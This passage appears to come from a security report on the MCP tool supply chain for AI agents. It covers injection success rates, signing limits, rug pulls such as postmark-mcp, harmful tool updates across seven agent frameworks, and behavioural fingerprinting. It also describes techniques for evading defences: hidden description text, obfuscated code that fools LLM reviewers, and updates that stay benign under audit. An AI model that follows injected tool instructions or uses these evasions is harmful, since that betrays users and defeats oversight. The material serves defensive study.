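The researchers used 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two earlier benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, and used five MCP servers, including one built to be hostile. The researchers ran the attacks with ordinary MCP and then with AttestMCP, and used the same tools without MCP as a baseline.

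| Type of attack | Without MCP | Ordinary MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in content that a server retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| A server sending prompts to the host's model | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The overall figures are slightly inconsistent with the rows above them. Any mix of the four attack types that averages 52.8 percent under ordinary MCP would average at least 13.8 percent under AttestMCP. The reduction would be large either way.

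AttestMCP combines five mechanisms. Servers present capability certificates, and every message carries a keyed hash, computed with a secret that both sides hold. Timestamps and one-time numbers prevent replays. The host labels any prompt that comes from a server so it can't pass for the user's. Information may move from one server to another only with the user's permission. Maloyan and Namiot enabled all five together, so the experiment can't show directly how much each contributed.

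In a separate test of isolation between servers, 61.3 percent of cross-server attacks succeeded without isolation, 31.7 percent when the user had to approve each flow of information between servers, and 8.7 percent when the host banned such flows. AttestMCP's cross-server result is also 8.7 percent, even though its default setting is supposed to be user approval. The main experiment probably enforced the ban, in which case isolation explains the entire gain for these attacks. It is also possible that the experiment used user approval and the other mechanisms happened to lower the rate to the same figure.

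Even if isolation helped, agents completed only 61.8 percent of their tasks under it, compared with 94.2 percent without it. The studio's agent could no longer take the dollar amount from the converter and put it into an email through another server, which is most of what the studio wants it to do. Isolation also needs little cryptography, because the host already tracks which connection each message arrived on.

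Certificates may have helped more against attacks that use sampling, a feature that lets a server send prompts to the host's model. A host could refuse sampling requests from any server whose certificate doesn't list the capability, and label the requests it accepts. But the July revision deprecated sampling, which still works for now but which new software should not adopt. This part of the gain will disappear when the feature is removed.

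Message authentication cannot detect hostile text in a web page or file, because an honest server fetched the text and sent it on unchanged. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4 percent to this kind of attack. The fall from 47.8 to 18.4 percent is probably due more to isolation, which keeps an injected instruction from reaching a second server. Another possible explanation is that the host rejected the hostile test server because it lacked a certificate, but Maloyan and Namiot do not report whether the server had one.

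The results also assume that users read every permission request carefully, and the researchers did not try to attack AttestMCP itself. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without asking reduced cross-server attacks to 47.2 percent, so the stronger enforcement did matter, but how much the signatures contributed is unknown.

The delay is easier to establish. Verification adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the host has to validate a certificate afresh, and 2.4 milliseconds once the result is cached. A model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, so the studio would not notice the delay.

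### What a valid signature leaves open

To check a signature, the host recomputes a hash from particular data, so the check misses changes to anything outside that data. Suppose the converter's publisher signs the name, description and input schema but not the display title. Someone who can alter the definition on its way to the studio could then retitle the tool "Official Bank Converter", and the signature would remain valid. Assay has the same limit, since a change to the output schema affects neither of the two hashes it stores. Under ATSA, hosts ignore any field they don't recognise and leave it out of the signed form. This is safe as long as no other part of the host acts on that field.

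*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft, describes signed records of decisions about tool calls. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the decision and the time, but omits the contents of the request to protect private data. A receipt could prove that the studio's system allowed a currency conversion at noon, but not that the amount was 2,400 euros.

In SMCP, the tool service or a security gateway signs each result with a timestamp. Suppose the converter returned "2400 EUR = 2704.80 USD, rate 1.127" when the true rate was 1.15. The signature would let the studio prove later who had sent that figure, which could be useful in a dispute, but it wouldn't reveal the error, because a false result can be signed in the same way as a true one. If a gateway signed the result, the signature would prove only that the gateway had passed it on, not that the converter had produced it.

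A correct result can also mislead if it is old. The signature on last month's conversion is still valid today, so the signed data has to include the time or a number that the studio chose for this request. AttestMCP rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or that reuse a one-time number. Unlike a signature, its keyed hash can't prove to a third party who produced a message, because both sides hold the secret and the studio could have produced the hash itself.

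### Stolen keys and dishonest publishers

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can produce valid signatures. How much signing helps against an account takeover, which apparently led to the malicious MemOS packages, depends on where the publisher keeps the key. If the key is on a separate device, an attacker who controls only the npm account cannot sign a new release. If the signing system accepts the account itself as proof of identity, as AttestMCP does for open-source servers, the attacker may be able to obtain a new certificate. Provenance can help because a package built on the attacker's laptop lacks a valid record from the usual build service. An attacker who can also change the source repository can avoid this check by having that service build the malicious version.

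Key management doesn't help against a publisher who intended harm from the beginning, because that publisher signs with their own key, keeps it safe and passes every check. Maloyan and Namiot list this among AttestMCP's limits, and Metere leaves the misconduct of an admitted server to other defences. OX Security found that most of the malicious components it flagged were harmful in the first version it saw, which suggests that publishers who intend harm from the beginning are the common case. Signing does make misconduct easier to trace, and once people discover one bad tool they can block everything else signed with the same key. However, the publisher can then register another domain and start again.

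The studio has to decide in advance whose signature it expects, because a tool with a nearly identical name can have a valid signature from its own publisher. A host that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept that tool. Many users never check a signature. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 percent included instructions to download and run code directly from a GitHub address with no integrity check.

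### What MCP and its registry require

MCP does not require anyone to sign a tool definition. Kanellopoulos observed in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that the November 2025 specification gives clients no way to confirm that a description is what the publisher wrote. The list of changes in the July 2026 revision does not include one either. Servers should now identify themselves in every result, but a malicious server can give any name. Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool named `convert_currency`.

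A tool definition can include annotations, such as a flag that marks the tool as read-only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server. The protocol provides no cryptographic way to acquire that knowledge. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists missing integrity and verification controls among the threats to MCP.

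The official registry partly addresses publisher identity. When it opened as a preview in September 2025, it required publishers to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. It held only descriptions of servers, while the packages stayed on npm, PyPI and similar sites, so a listing showed who controlled the name but did not guarantee anything about the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, which sets the agenda for the project's security group, lists as an open topic whether supply-chain integrity belongs in the protocol, the registry or a companion standard. Tool identity across servers is also an open topic.

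According to Stanley, in *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, Microsoft plans a registry of MCP servers for Windows that would require signed code and restrict silent changes to tool definitions. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing both messages and tool definitions in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the record of its first version lists no responsible IETF director.

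Metere's ATSA, number 2809, is the proposal closest to MCP's own process. His paper of 2 June 2026 describes submission to the maintainers as a next step, and the security group's charter of 13 June already lists the proposal as a draft. It was not among the accepted and final proposals in Model Context Protocol's index as of 28 November 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, and it returns to draft status if its author later finds one. Even if the maintainers accept ATSA, hosts would gain a standard way to verify a server but still have none for verifying the text of a tool definition.

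## What an approval covers when a tool changes

When the studio allows its agent to use the converter, the host has to record what the studio approved to detect when the tool needs approval again. It can record the publisher, the tool's name, its definition, or the exact files that make up its implementation. Each choice lets different changes through without another review.

| The approval covers | The host asks again when | A rug pull that gets through |
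|---|---|---|
| The publisher | The tool comes from someone else | Any harmful release from the same publisher, or from a thief with the publisher's key or account |
| The name | The name changes | Any harmful change that keeps the name |
| The definition | The name, description or input schema changes | Harmful code behind the same definition, as in converters B and C |
| The exact implementation | Any approved file changes | False data from outside, such as a wrong rate from the rate service |

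Most local servers keep their definition in the same files as their code, so a hash of those files usually covers both. The hash does not cover anything the program fetches later.

### Approving a publisher or a name

Approving a publisher takes the least work, because the studio decides once to trust a company and then accepts whatever it releases. In November 2025, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed three versions of the MCP server package `@postman/postman-mcp-server` as malicious (OSV, 2025). Postman makes software for developers, and npm lets only members of the `@postman` group publish under that prefix. A rule that accepted everything from this publisher would have accepted all three versions.

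Tying an approval to a name is weaker still. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes this flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A project's settings file gives each MCP server a label and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once, then tied the approval to the label. Anyone who could edit a shared project could later put a different command under the same label, and Cursor would run it without asking. Cursor released a fix 13 days after the researchers reported the problem, and it now asks again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

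Other companies warn administrators not to rely on names. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets administrators list permitted servers by web address, command or name, but its instructions state that a name is "not a security control" because users choose the label. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes the same three options for the Copilot coding assistant and calls the name a convenience. An older Copilot feature, which limits users to servers in a company's registry, still checks only names or ID numbers. GitHub acknowledges that users can get around this restriction by editing a configuration file.

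Matching the address or command is stricter, but neither determines which code will run. An address can change owners, and a command that names no version, such as `npx -y server` in Anthropic's instructions, can run newer code than was approved.

### Approving a definition

OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a system in which administrators approve tool definitions. When an administrator approves a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. If the developer later rewrites a description or adds a tool, the change has no effect until an administrator reviews it. ChatGPT shows the administrator how each existing tool has changed and leaves new tools switched off. If an honest converter turned into converter A, whose description asks for copies of invoices, that request would appear in the comparison before it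 could reach the model.

The code behind a tool's definition can change after the definition is approved. According to a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff in the developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks the list of tools when a developer submits an app but sends every call to the developer's live server.

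Suppose the studio approves the remote converter on Monday, and on Tuesday the publisher installs a new program at the same address, which converts at 1.127 instead of 1.15 but sends the same definition. If D is the definition and H the hash function, the host is checking that

H(D today) = H(D approved).

The equation does not include the program, so changing the program cannot make the check fail. To detect the new program, the studio would need evidence about the code that is running, such as the hardware attestation described earlier.

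### The text that a person approves

Approval also assumes that the person has seen the definition. The host displays the definition on an approval screen and separately passes it to the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require the displayed text to match what the model receives. A screen may shorten a long description, leave out the input schema or fail to display part of the text, while the model receives it all. Someone at the studio could approve "Convert an amount of money at today's rate" without seeing a further sentence that asks for the invoices.

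Storing a hash doesn't close this gap, because the hash covers the complete text, including the part that nobody saw, and will match at every later check. Rashidi proposes an approval screen that shows exactly what the model will receive. A host could also refuse any definition that it cannot display in full, or give an LLM judge the same unprocessed text that the agent's model receives.

Rashidi also tested whether MCP would force a new approval when a server changed a definition the user had already accepted. It did not, and the result was the same with three independently written server libraries.

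### The postmark-mcp package

A real rug pull shows how the levels of approval differ in practice. In September 2025 the email company Postmark warned that someone had impersonated it by publishing an npm package named `postmark-mcp`. The first 15 versions only let an agent send email through Postmark's service. Version 1.0.16 also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that the only change was one added line. The agent still saw a tool that sent email and reported success.

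A studio that accepted Postmark's tools only from Postmark itself would have rejected the package, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. A studio that looked up the package's actual developer might well have approved him, since Koi describes an engineer with a real name and a record of legitimate projects. That approval would have let version 1.0.16 through, as would an approval of the name or the definition, neither of which changed. A studio that had approved the exact files of version 1.0.15 would have kept running those files.

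Accounts differ on how long the package was harmless. Koi says users had trusted the tool for months and were downloading it 1,500 times a week. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package had 1,643 downloads in total, and that the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days. Koi, which sells a product for screening packages, also estimated that the attacker received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, based on a guess that 300 organisations were using the package.

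The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies already installed kept sending him their users' email.

### Seven agent frameworks and a harmful update

The November 2026 study *Beyond Prompt Injection* tested what happens when a harmless tool receives a harmful update. It covered seven agent frameworks (the programs that connect a model to its tools): Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

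The researchers wrote a tool that tidies text by removing stray spaces and extra blank lines. They installed a harmless version in each framework, then replaced it with an update that had the same name, description and input schema. The update still tidied the text, but each call also did one of three things the user had not requested: it sent a file of fake passwords to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they could confirm it from the test server, the order record or the note itself. They scored the user's own task separately.

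For comparison, the researchers also submitted tools that were already harmful at admission, and they tried tools with harmful instructions in the description instead of the code. A language model reviewed each tool's code before its first use. The frameworks don't do this by default, but the researchers added the review to test whether the timing of the harm mattered.

| What was harmful, and when it arrived | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
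|---|---|---|
| Code, in an update | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Code, at admission | 0% | 0% |
| Description, in an update | 20.2% | 96.4% |
| Description, at admission | 2.9% | 9.5% |

The review blocked the harmful code every time it was submitted for admission, which also made the users' tasks fail. The same code succeeded as an update because nothing reviewed it again. Even in an update, harmful descriptions succeeded less often than harmful code, because they worked only if the model made an extra call. The framework affected whether the model made that call. With the same model, Claude Code made it in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none.

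The top row covers 21 combinations of framework and harmful act, with 100 tasks each, all using GLM-5.3-Flash. Both rates were somewhat lower with other models. The study's headline figures average these results with those from the 21 combinations that used other models: 97.6 percent of attacks succeeded, and agents completed 95.9 percent of legitimate tasks. The attack also worked with a tool that makes calendar files and one that computes statistics from tables of data. In 33 calls to the statistics tool, the model supplied badly formed data, and both the statistics and the attack failed.

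All seven frameworks ran the new code with the permissions the user had given the old code. This finding is more useful than the success rate near 100 percent, which is unsurprising because code that runs at every call can do harm at every call. Some frameworks asked the user to confirm individual calls, but a user who approves a request to tidy a document hasn't examined the program that will do it. The researchers wrote the tools and installed the updates themselves through each framework's normal loading mechanism, so the study doesn't measure how often users receive harmful updates.

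### Three ways to check an update

An exact hash blocks every unapproved change, harmless or not. The researchers tried a more permissive rule based on TLSH, a type of fingerprint that changes only a little when a file changes a little. The host measures the distance between the old and new fingerprints and accepts the update if

distance(old file, new file) < t,

where t is a threshold chosen in advance. The three harmful updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233. The researchers compared them with 40 legitimate updates, half of them small edits and half new features. The new features had distances between 173 and 221.

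With t set to 145, the rule blocked all three harmful updates, but it also blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate ones, including every new feature. With t set to 233, it accepted all 40 legitimate updates and blocked only one harmful update. Any value that blocks all three harmful updates also blocks every new feature, because two of the harmful updates altered the file less than any new feature did.

The legitimate updates all started from a file of only 808 bytes, where a new feature is a large change. Real updates caused fewer false alarms. The threshold of 145 blocked one of 18 past changes to MCP servers from Amazon Web Services and GitHub. However, a harmful addition is also a smaller share of a larger file. The researchers' harmful test versions of two real files had distances of 9 and 3, while an ordinary maintenance change to the first file had a distance of 22. A similarity rule would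 probably also have accepted the single line added to `postmark-mcp`.

Reviewing the code gave much better results, as long as the reviewer could read it. The researchers used a Cisco scanner with GLM-5.3-Flash as its model, and ran an update only if the scanner approved it. The scanner rejected 98.3 percent of the readable harmful updates, and no attack succeeded. The researchers then made the code hard to read, using software that companies use to protect their programs from copying. The scanner rejected only 6.7 percent of these harmful updates, and attacks succeeded in 85.0 percent of tasks.

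The reviewer also needs to see the whole program. When it saw only a 2,000-character excerpt of each package that left out the harmful part, it approved all 15 of the readable harmful packages in that test. When it saw the full code, it rejected 14 and could not decide on the other.

A defender can respond by refusing code that nobody can read. SkillSpector, a scanner from Nvidia, rejected every hard-to-read package in the study, including all three harmful updates and all 20 legitimate ones. It rejected none of the readable harmful updates, so a defender would also need a reviewer like Cisco's. The studio could adopt this policy easily because it can find another currency converter, but it would be harder for a company that depends on a supplier who protects its code.

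The researchers also ran updates in an isolated test environment and monitored the updates' behaviour. In the main test, these runtime audits flagged all 30 runs of harmful versions and none of the 30 runs of benign ones. Making the code hard to read had no effect, because the audits are based on what a program does.

An audit can only detect what happens during the test, though. One update did harm only for certain inputs, and the audit flagged it only when the test included such an input. Another was harmless in all ten audits but did harm in all ten ordinary runs. The code reviewer rejected the readable version of that update but approved the hard-to-read version, which therefore passed both the audit and the code review.

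An audit took 112.8 seconds on average and cost about 0.7 US cents in model fees, compared with 18.0 seconds and just under 0.5 cents for a code review. The comparison is rough because the review figures come from earlier runs under different conditions. The researchers consider audits expensive for repeated checks, but one audit per update is affordable even for a small business. If the studio's tools received 20 updates a week, auditing each one once would take about 38 minutes of computer time and cost about 14 cents. The time and fees increase when a defender tries many inputs and environments to find behaviour that a single test would miss, because each combination needs its own run.

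### Tying approval to the examined code

Under one proposal, permission to run should belong to the specific code that somebody examined, not to the tool's identity. In the frameworks tested, a tool remained trusted after its code changed. The host would instead hash the tool's code together with the exact libraries it uses, and store that hash with the approval. If the hash later differed, the new code would have to pass a review before it could run. A valid signature would not carry an old approval over to new code, because a publisher can sign a harmful update. The proposal also includes limits on what approved code can do, since a hash identifies a program without restricting it.

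This rule would have sent the harmful update to review in all seven frameworks. The outcome would then depend on the quality of the review. The rule doesn't help with tools that were harmful from the start, like most of the malicious components OX Security flagged. It also doesn't help with a remote converter whose running code the studio can't verify.

Strict pinning creates its own risk because it delays security fixes along with other updates. Suppose the converter's publisher announces a serious flaw on Monday and releases a fix the same day. If the studio reviews updates on Fridays, it will run a program with a publicly known flaw for four days.

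Waiting to install new releases can also protect users. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed `postmark-mcp` as malicious nine days after the reported date of its harmful release. A studio that waited two weeks before installing any release would have heard about the attack in time, but it would also have waited two weeks to fix every known flaw. It could exempt security fixes from the wait and still review them. An attacker can call any release a security fix, so the studio should look for confirmation from someone other than the publisher.

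A developer in the forum thread on updates to ChatGPT's public apps reported that approval took about two weeks. jbrodriguez, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, asked about a small change to one tool description and learned that it required a new draft, a new scan and another review. But a change to the code on a remote server, whether a repair or something harmful, takes effect immediately because the calls already go there.

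In company workspaces, calls can fail when a tool no longer matches its snapshot. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT does not notify administrators that an app needs review, so an employee may find that the converter has stopped working while the administrator who could approve the new version does not know about it.

Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue, where people approve changes without reading them. Cursor's rule triggers a request even when someone adds a space. If the host also hashes libraries, routine updates add many more. The pinned server described earlier ran with 15 different sets of libraries in five weeks, which would have triggered at least 14 requests. Ten such servers would trigger about 28 a week. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Those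 settings cover a tool's actions, not its updates, but involve the same trade-off between oversight and interruption.

Software can do much of this work, because approval can be tied to examined code without a person doing every examination. In the study, the Cisco scanner approved all 100 readable versions of legitimate updates. A code review followed by one runtime audit would take a little over two minutes, so a security fix would wait minutes instead of days. The studio could then ask a person to look only at updates that are flagged by either check, contain unreadable code, or change the tool's definition or permissions. For the rest, it would accept the risk that an update contains harmful behaviour that the code review missed and the audit did not trigger.

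## Recognising a tool by its responses

The studio can't inspect a remote converter's code, but it can send the converter test conversions and record the answers when it admits the tool. Repeating the conversions later and comparing the answers might catch changes that a definition hash misses.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of test. In it, behavioural identity means that a tool's responses to a set of test inputs agree with trusted responses recorded at admission. This differs from cryptographic identity. A stranger's program that gives the same answers as the honest converter has the same behavioural identity, even though the stranger can't produce the honest publisher's signature. A correctly signed new release of the converter has a different behavioural identity if it rounds to whole dollars.

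A tool can also match its record perfectly and still be unsafe, as a converter would be if it had always sent the studio's files elsewhere. *MCPShield* (2026) addresses safety more directly by sending a tool mock requests and having an LLM judge whether each response fits the tool's description.

Researchers had already used the idea to test language models sold as online services. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the output of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with that of the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 differed. The test could show that a service had changed the model's output, but not why. ProbeID applies a similar comparison to tools, and can also pick the genuine tool from several that share a description.

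### How ProbeID checks a tool

1. At admission, ProbeID generates valid test inputs, or probes, from the tool's input schema. For the converter, these might be ordinary and extreme amounts in various pairs of currencies.
2. It sends the probes to the trusted tool and normalises the responses. It removes timestamps, request numbers and other listed fields that change from call to call, sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places. The probes and their normalised responses form a bank.
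3. When the agent needs the tool, ProbeID secretly draws a random sample from the bank and sends it to each candidate.
4. It measures how far each response is from the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages these distances for each candidate.
5. It accepts the candidate with the smallest average. If even that average is too large, or the runner-up is too close, ProbeID abstains.

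The distance is roughly the share of fields that differ. Suppose the converter returned five separate fields: the amount, the two currencies, the rate and the converted sum. Converter C uses a wrong rate, so its last two fields would differ, giving a distance of 2/5 = 0.4. Exact equality, a simpler comparison, counts any difference as a distance of 1.

The probes must be secret because a dishonest tool that knew them could answer only those correctly. If an altered tool answers honestly on 90 percent of possible inputs, 16 random probes have an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of including at least one that exposes it. In a live test close to these conditions, ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 84 percent of trials and abstained in the rest. When the attacker already knew a fixed set of probes, ProbeID abstained every time.

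### How many probes are enough

For a version of ProbeID that must always choose a candidate, Chen and colleagues prove that the choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ).

Here m is the number of probes, and ln is the natural logarithm. Attackers have added up to k impostors to the registry's n tools, so there are at most n + k candidates. The user sets δ, the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. The margin γ is the smallest gap between the genuine tool's expected distance from the record and that of any wrong candidate.

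The proof treats each measured average as an estimate and bounds its error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of values between 0 and 1, the probability that one estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that any of the n + k estimates is that far off is at most n + k times that bound. If every estimate is off by less than γ/2, the genuine tool must have the smallest average. Setting ε = γ/2 and keeping the total probability below δ gives the formula.

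With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(20/0.05) = ln 400, or about 5.99:

- For γ = 0.5, 2/0.25 × 5.99 = 47.9, so 48 probes are enough.
- For γ = 0.2, 2/0.04 × 5.99 = 299.6, so 300 are enough.

A smaller margin requires many more probes, while extra impostors add only a few. With γ = 0.5, going from 10 to 100 candidates raises the number of probes from 48 to 67. But each probe goes to every candidate, so the number of calls rises from 480 to 6,700.

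The guarantee assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that γ is above zero. It also assumes that ProbeID draws the probes at random and that no response depends on earlier calls. The studio can't know γ for an attack it hasn't seen, but it can use the formula to work out the smallest change that a given number of probes can reliably reveal.

Allowing ProbeID to abstain lowers the risk of a wrong choice but makes it harder to reach a decision. It then needs about four times as many probes (192 and 1,199 in the two examples) to guarantee the same probability of returning the genuine tool.

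The studio normally has one converter at one address, so there is no runner-up to compare. ProbeID then accepts the tool if its average distance is no more than the genuine tool's usual distance plus an allowance for sampling error:

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

At δ = 0.05, this allowance is 0.06 with 512 probes and 0.51 with seven. Refusal is guaranteed only when the margin exceeds twice the allowance. With seven probes, the margin would have to be more than 1, which is impossible because no distance can exceed 1.

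### Results on recorded responses

For their main benchmark, Chen and colleagues used stored responses from real online services. They created impostors that copied a tool's description but changed its output values or dropped a field. With eight impostors and at most 12 probes per case, ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 95.6 percent of 450 cases. Three methods that relied on descriptions were right 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing at random among the nine candidates. All 20 of ProbeID's misses were ties, in which an impostor's responses matched the genuine ones after normalisation.

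ProbeID scored 95.6 percent when it had to choose in every case. When the same 450 cases were rescored with a cautious rule for abstaining, it decided only 69, all correctly. The benchmark was also fairly easy. The table shows the share of correct choices for each method, including a shortcut that uses only each response's type and length, in a larger set of cases with four impostors.

| Comparison | Stable responses | Extra changing fields that normalisation misses | 20% of values randomly altered |
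|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeID's distance | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Exact equality | 95.2% | 8.3% | 64.1% |
| Statistical test adapted from Gao and colleagues | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Type and length only | 92.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Definition hash | 20.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |

Checking for exact equality works as well as ProbeID's distance when a tool always gives the same response to the same input. It fails when every response contains something new, such as a request number under an unfamiliar name, because even the genuine tool never matches its record. The statistical test handles randomly altered values best, but it lacks ProbeID's mathematical guarantee.

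An LLM judge can make the same comparison. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the recorded responses and each candidate's responses. With eight impostors, the judge was right in 95.0 percent of cases, compared with 95.2 percent for ProbeID. It did slightly better than ProbeID with two or four impostors. A 7-billion-parameter judge fell to 84.4 percent with eight. The large judge took 3.4 seconds per decision on a graphics processor, while ProbeID took 3.5 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core. Both times exclude the probe calls, which can take much longer.

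### Wrong answers in a working agent

The researchers next tested ProbeID in an agent that used four MCP servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the servers with altered versions that kept the same names and definitions, and ran 16 tasks. To find wrong answers, they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers with the same arguments.

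Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls that could be checked returned wrong values, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID using up to 512 probes per tool, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting nine tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. It refused none when the servers were genuine. The number of affected tasks was the same across three runs of each setup. The benchmark's own task-success score was 100 percent throughout, so an operator who checked only whether the agent finished its work would have missed the wrong values.

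All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose altered behaviour no probe triggered. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. The probes named matrices that did not exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. The other converts batches of measurements. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion the researchers had altered. Both altered tools had a distance of exactly zero, so repeating the same probes could not have exposed them. Somebody who knew the tools could write better probes, for instance by creating a matrix before asking for its determinant.

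With up to 32 probes per tool, exact equality left 22 wrong calls in eight tasks and used 8,412 probe calls, compared with 126,428 for ProbeID's distance. A wrong conversion changes only one of several fields, so exact equality gives a margin γ four to five times larger. The formula for the required number of probes divides by γ², so exact equality needs 16 to 25 times fewer.

### Eleven weeks of real servers

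Registry records can't show how often real tools change their responses. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, points out that the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions or monitor how tools behave. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 3.3 percent of published server descriptions changed within 30 days, but it also had no data on what the tools did.

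Chen and colleagues therefore recorded responses from 59 tools on 16 real servers, each pinned to an exact version, and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation. (The researchers excluded three other apparent changes that their own equipment had caused.)

None of the changes in the seven tools was evidence of an attack. Three were weather tools, whose answers should change. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon Web Services documentation, and the average distance of its responses from the original record rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55, although its recorded version stayed the same. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of their servers, because the installer could choose a different release of a library that writes error messages.

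A behavioural check can miss changes like these. When the researchers applied exact equality to the final set of responses, with up to 32 probes per tool, the check refused only three of the seven changed tools. Of the four it accepted, three had just one recorded probe, which was too few for a refusal. The fourth tool's responses had varied so much at admission that its threshold was useless.

### Converters B and C

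Converter B would pass every check. ProbeID uses only responses, and B gives the same responses as the honest converter, so the distance between the two is zero for any number of probes.

Converter C changes its responses, but so does an honest converter whenever exchange rates move. Suppose the studio records a rate of 1.15 on Monday and the true rate is 1.16 on Tuesday. The honest converter has a distance of 0.4 because its rate and converted sum differ from the record. Converter C has the same distance, since ProbeID treats any two different numbers as equally far apart. A threshold that accepts the honest converter therefore also accepts C. Removing the rate and the sum before comparing would also hide the fraud.

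This difficulty arose in tests of ProbeID on 38 tools, using replacements designed in advance. For the most variable weather tool, a replacement that changed every answer still passed the basic check with all 96 probes, because the threshold was above the largest possible distance.

The studio could choose a converter that accepts a date and test it with rates from past days, which should not change. This test would catch converter C if it also lowered past rates, but not if it lowered only today's. The studio still needs a second source to check today's rate.

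Occasional changes are hard to catch even in stable tools. When the researchers changed the answers to about one input in twenty, the basic check accepted 14 of 22 altered local tools after 512 probes. A stricter test, which they added after seeing the results, caught all 14. It also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, including those that only added a field or reworded an error message. The studio would have to review each of these updates and record a new set of responses.

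*ToolContractGate* (2026), a design for checking tool calls against stored contracts, notes that checking a file's hash before each call would still leave a gap between the check and the call unless the system ensured that the version it checked was the one that ran. A behavioural check has the same gap, because a remote server can change after the last probe, or one copy of it can answer the probes while another handles the real call.

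### Tools that remember earlier calls

Some tools give different answers because earlier calls have changed their stored data. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds one at every call and returns the running total, and an altered version that adds two. When the tests shared one session, even the genuine counter had moved past its recorded totals, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. It chose correctly in all 30 when each test started with a fresh copy. The probes within a test still depended on one another, so the formula doesn't cover this result.

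The studio can start a fresh copy of a local server, but it would need the publisher to provide a test version of a remote one. Probing also runs the tool, so testing an email tool on its live server could send hundreds of real emails. The researchers therefore confine probes to read-only tools and isolated test copies.

### A reference recorded too late

Suppose the date-based converter C was already lowering rates by two percent when the studio recorded its responses. ProbeID would store the false rates and accept the converter for as long as it kept returning them. If the publisher later corrected the rates, ProbeID would reject the corrected version. OX Security's findings suggest that most malicious tools are already harmful when their responses are first recorded.

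A system that learns from ordinary use has the same weakness. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes SHIELD, a monitor that needs no probes. It treats a server's early responses in a session as normal and flags later ones that depart from them. In tests on servers that behaved honestly at first and then began to return manipulated results, SHIELD reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.5 to 42.7 percent, with a false-positive rate of 7.7 percent. It might flag a live converter whose rate fell from 1.15 to 1.127 during a session, but if the first response already used 1.127, SHIELD would treat that rate as normal.

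The studio can reduce the risk by checking the reference before trusting it. For a date-based converter, it could compare the recorded answers with the historical rates that central banks publish. Many other tools have no such independent source, so the studio would need to examine their code or record the responses from a copy it already had good reason to trust.

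## How semantic monitors judge tools, results and actions

When the studio has no trustworthy earlier version of a converter for comparison, it can still check the meaning of the text the converter gives the model. A semantic monitor does this separately from the agent. The protection it gives depends on what it reads, what it compares that text with, and what it may do after a bad verdict. A monitor that reads tool descriptions and can block a call gives different protection from one that reads every message but can only send an alert, even if both use the same model.

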